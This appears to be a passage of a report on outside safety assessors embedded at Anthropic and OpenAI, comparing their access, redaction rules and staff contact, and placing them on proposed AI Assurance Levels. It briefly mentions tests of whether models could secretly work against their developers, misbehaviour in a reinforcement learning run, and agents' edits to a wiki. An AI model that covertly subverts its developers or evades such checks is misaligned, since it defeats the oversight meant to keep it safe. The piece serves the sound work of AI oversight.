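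UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. Employees can point out problems that an assessor would not know to look for.

METR is the only assessor with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- At the first, an assessor investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.
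- At the second, she receives more information and can publish without permission, apart from redactions that she may challenge publicly.
- At the third, she has similar rights to publish and access close to that of an employee.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is on the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may later give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

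Security specialists disagreed about how much six people can achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

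Six people can't read everything, as Krell says, but they could check a random sample of safety alerts, as an auditor would check a sample of benefit decisions. Sampling is less useful for finding a single catastrophic mistake or for judging a system that changes every few weeks.

McCandlish said that METR's November report came from earlier work, separate from the embedded team. The report's heavy redactions therefore don't show how Anthropic will apply the October terms. A better test will come when Anthropic wants to remove something from one of the embedded team's reports and METR objects.

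### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which examine different parts of its work. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe their tasks.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice |
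| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results; a second test, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended |
| Goodfire | Study the calculations inside models to help monitor and correct their training |

OpenAI chose the training run, but METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It can follow an unexpected lead, so it has more freedom than an assessor who can only answer a fixed list of questions.

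Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to a third-party audit.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the limits on their access, which are clearer when compared with METR's terms at Anthropic.

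| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models subvert controls, for agreed models and periods |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Code, data, training results and model versions that bear on the claims |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model design | Information that is technically impractical to share, a security risk or valuable intellectual property |
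| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves the contacts; Apollo can suggest people |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
| If they disagree | METR can publicly challenge a redaction | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

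Each company makes the final decision on whether confidential evidence appears, and neither assessor can appeal to an independent referee. An assessor can embarrass the company over a redaction by explaining how much of her conclusion depended on the missing evidence. That may be enough when the company cares about its reputation, but it won't help readers decide who was right.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an *attestation* or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that her team ignored a series of alerts, Apollo might confirm this from the alert records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, and a careful assessor would want to confirm a casual remark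 anyway. But if the only other evidence is in a file that OpenAI is entitled to withhold, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, one of the researchers who had found the agents' wiki edits, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the staff's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

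OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

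OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. They may well meet those commitments, since the accord calls for independent assessment but doesn't require access like an employee's. Altman pledged that kind of access in September, and the published terms don't yet match his pledge. Mowshowitz is still glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose four credible organisations.

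### Why it matters who may approach an assessor

If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such a rule could matter if, for example, just five of a company's 500 researchers knew that a team had been ignoring alerts.

An assessor who interviews ten researchers at random has about a 10 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the ten, the chance could be zero, even if it picks them only because they know the systems best. If all five can approach the assessor privately, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one comes forward is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

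Now suppose the company will learn of the conversation, and this cuts each person's chance of coming forward to 3 per cent. The chance that she hears from at least one of them falls to 14 per cent (1 − 0.97⁵). The real figures are unknown, but the calculation shows why a private way to reach the assessor can be more useful than extra interviews. The October dismissals also matter to her work, because people who expect to lose their jobs will rarely come forward.

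A company needs some protection from employees who hand over secrets unrelated to safety. It could let staff speak privately to an assessor on company premises while keeping its right to check for confidential information before she publishes anything. The assessor would then hear about the ignored alerts, and the company could still stop her from publishing the design of a new model.

### AI Assurance Levels

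Arrangements with such different terms are hard to compare, and companies can describe all of them as independent assessment. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how much confidence an audit can justify:

1. The auditor examines particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information but heavy reliance on what the company tells her.
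2. She sees more non-public information, considers the organisation as a whole and relies less on the company's own statements.
3. She has enough lasting access and independent evidence to make serious deception by the company hard to hide.
4. She verifies the company's claims continuously, with methods that should withstand determined deception and are strong enough to support an international treaty.

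The levels describe the audit, not the company's safety, so a level 2 audit could find that a company is dangerous, and a company with only a level 1 audit could be safe. Brundage and colleagues see level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The higher levels will need methods that nobody has fully worked out.

The placements below are a judgement based on the published terms. They are not ratings by Brundage and colleagues or by the organisations involved.

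| Arrangement | Likely level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's spring report on four companies | 1, with elements of 2 | It covered whole companies and their internal models, but they chose much of the information and could leave silently |
| Hugging Face investigation | 1 | The records were detailed, but the visits were short and OpenAI set the dates |
| METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic | Between 1 and 2 | METR had 11 weeks and sensitive data, but examined one main question |
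| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | 2, if the access works as described | The scope is broad, and Anthropic can't veto the findings |
| OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR and Transluce | 1, with elements of 2 | The access is deep but limited to agreed claims, tests or training runs |

Goodfire is not in the table because its main task is to help OpenAI improve its models. The redactions in METR's autumn report had little effect on its placement because METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it from the public version. The assessment was therefore more thorough than readers can confirm.

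None of these arrangements reaches level 3, because a determined company could still deceive its assessor. At OpenAI, for instance, the Hugging Face investigators worked from copies that staff had prepared. To rule out a missing file, they would have had to search the original systems themselves and compare the results with records that OpenAI could not change, such as another company's server logs or hashes that an outside witness had stored before the attack.
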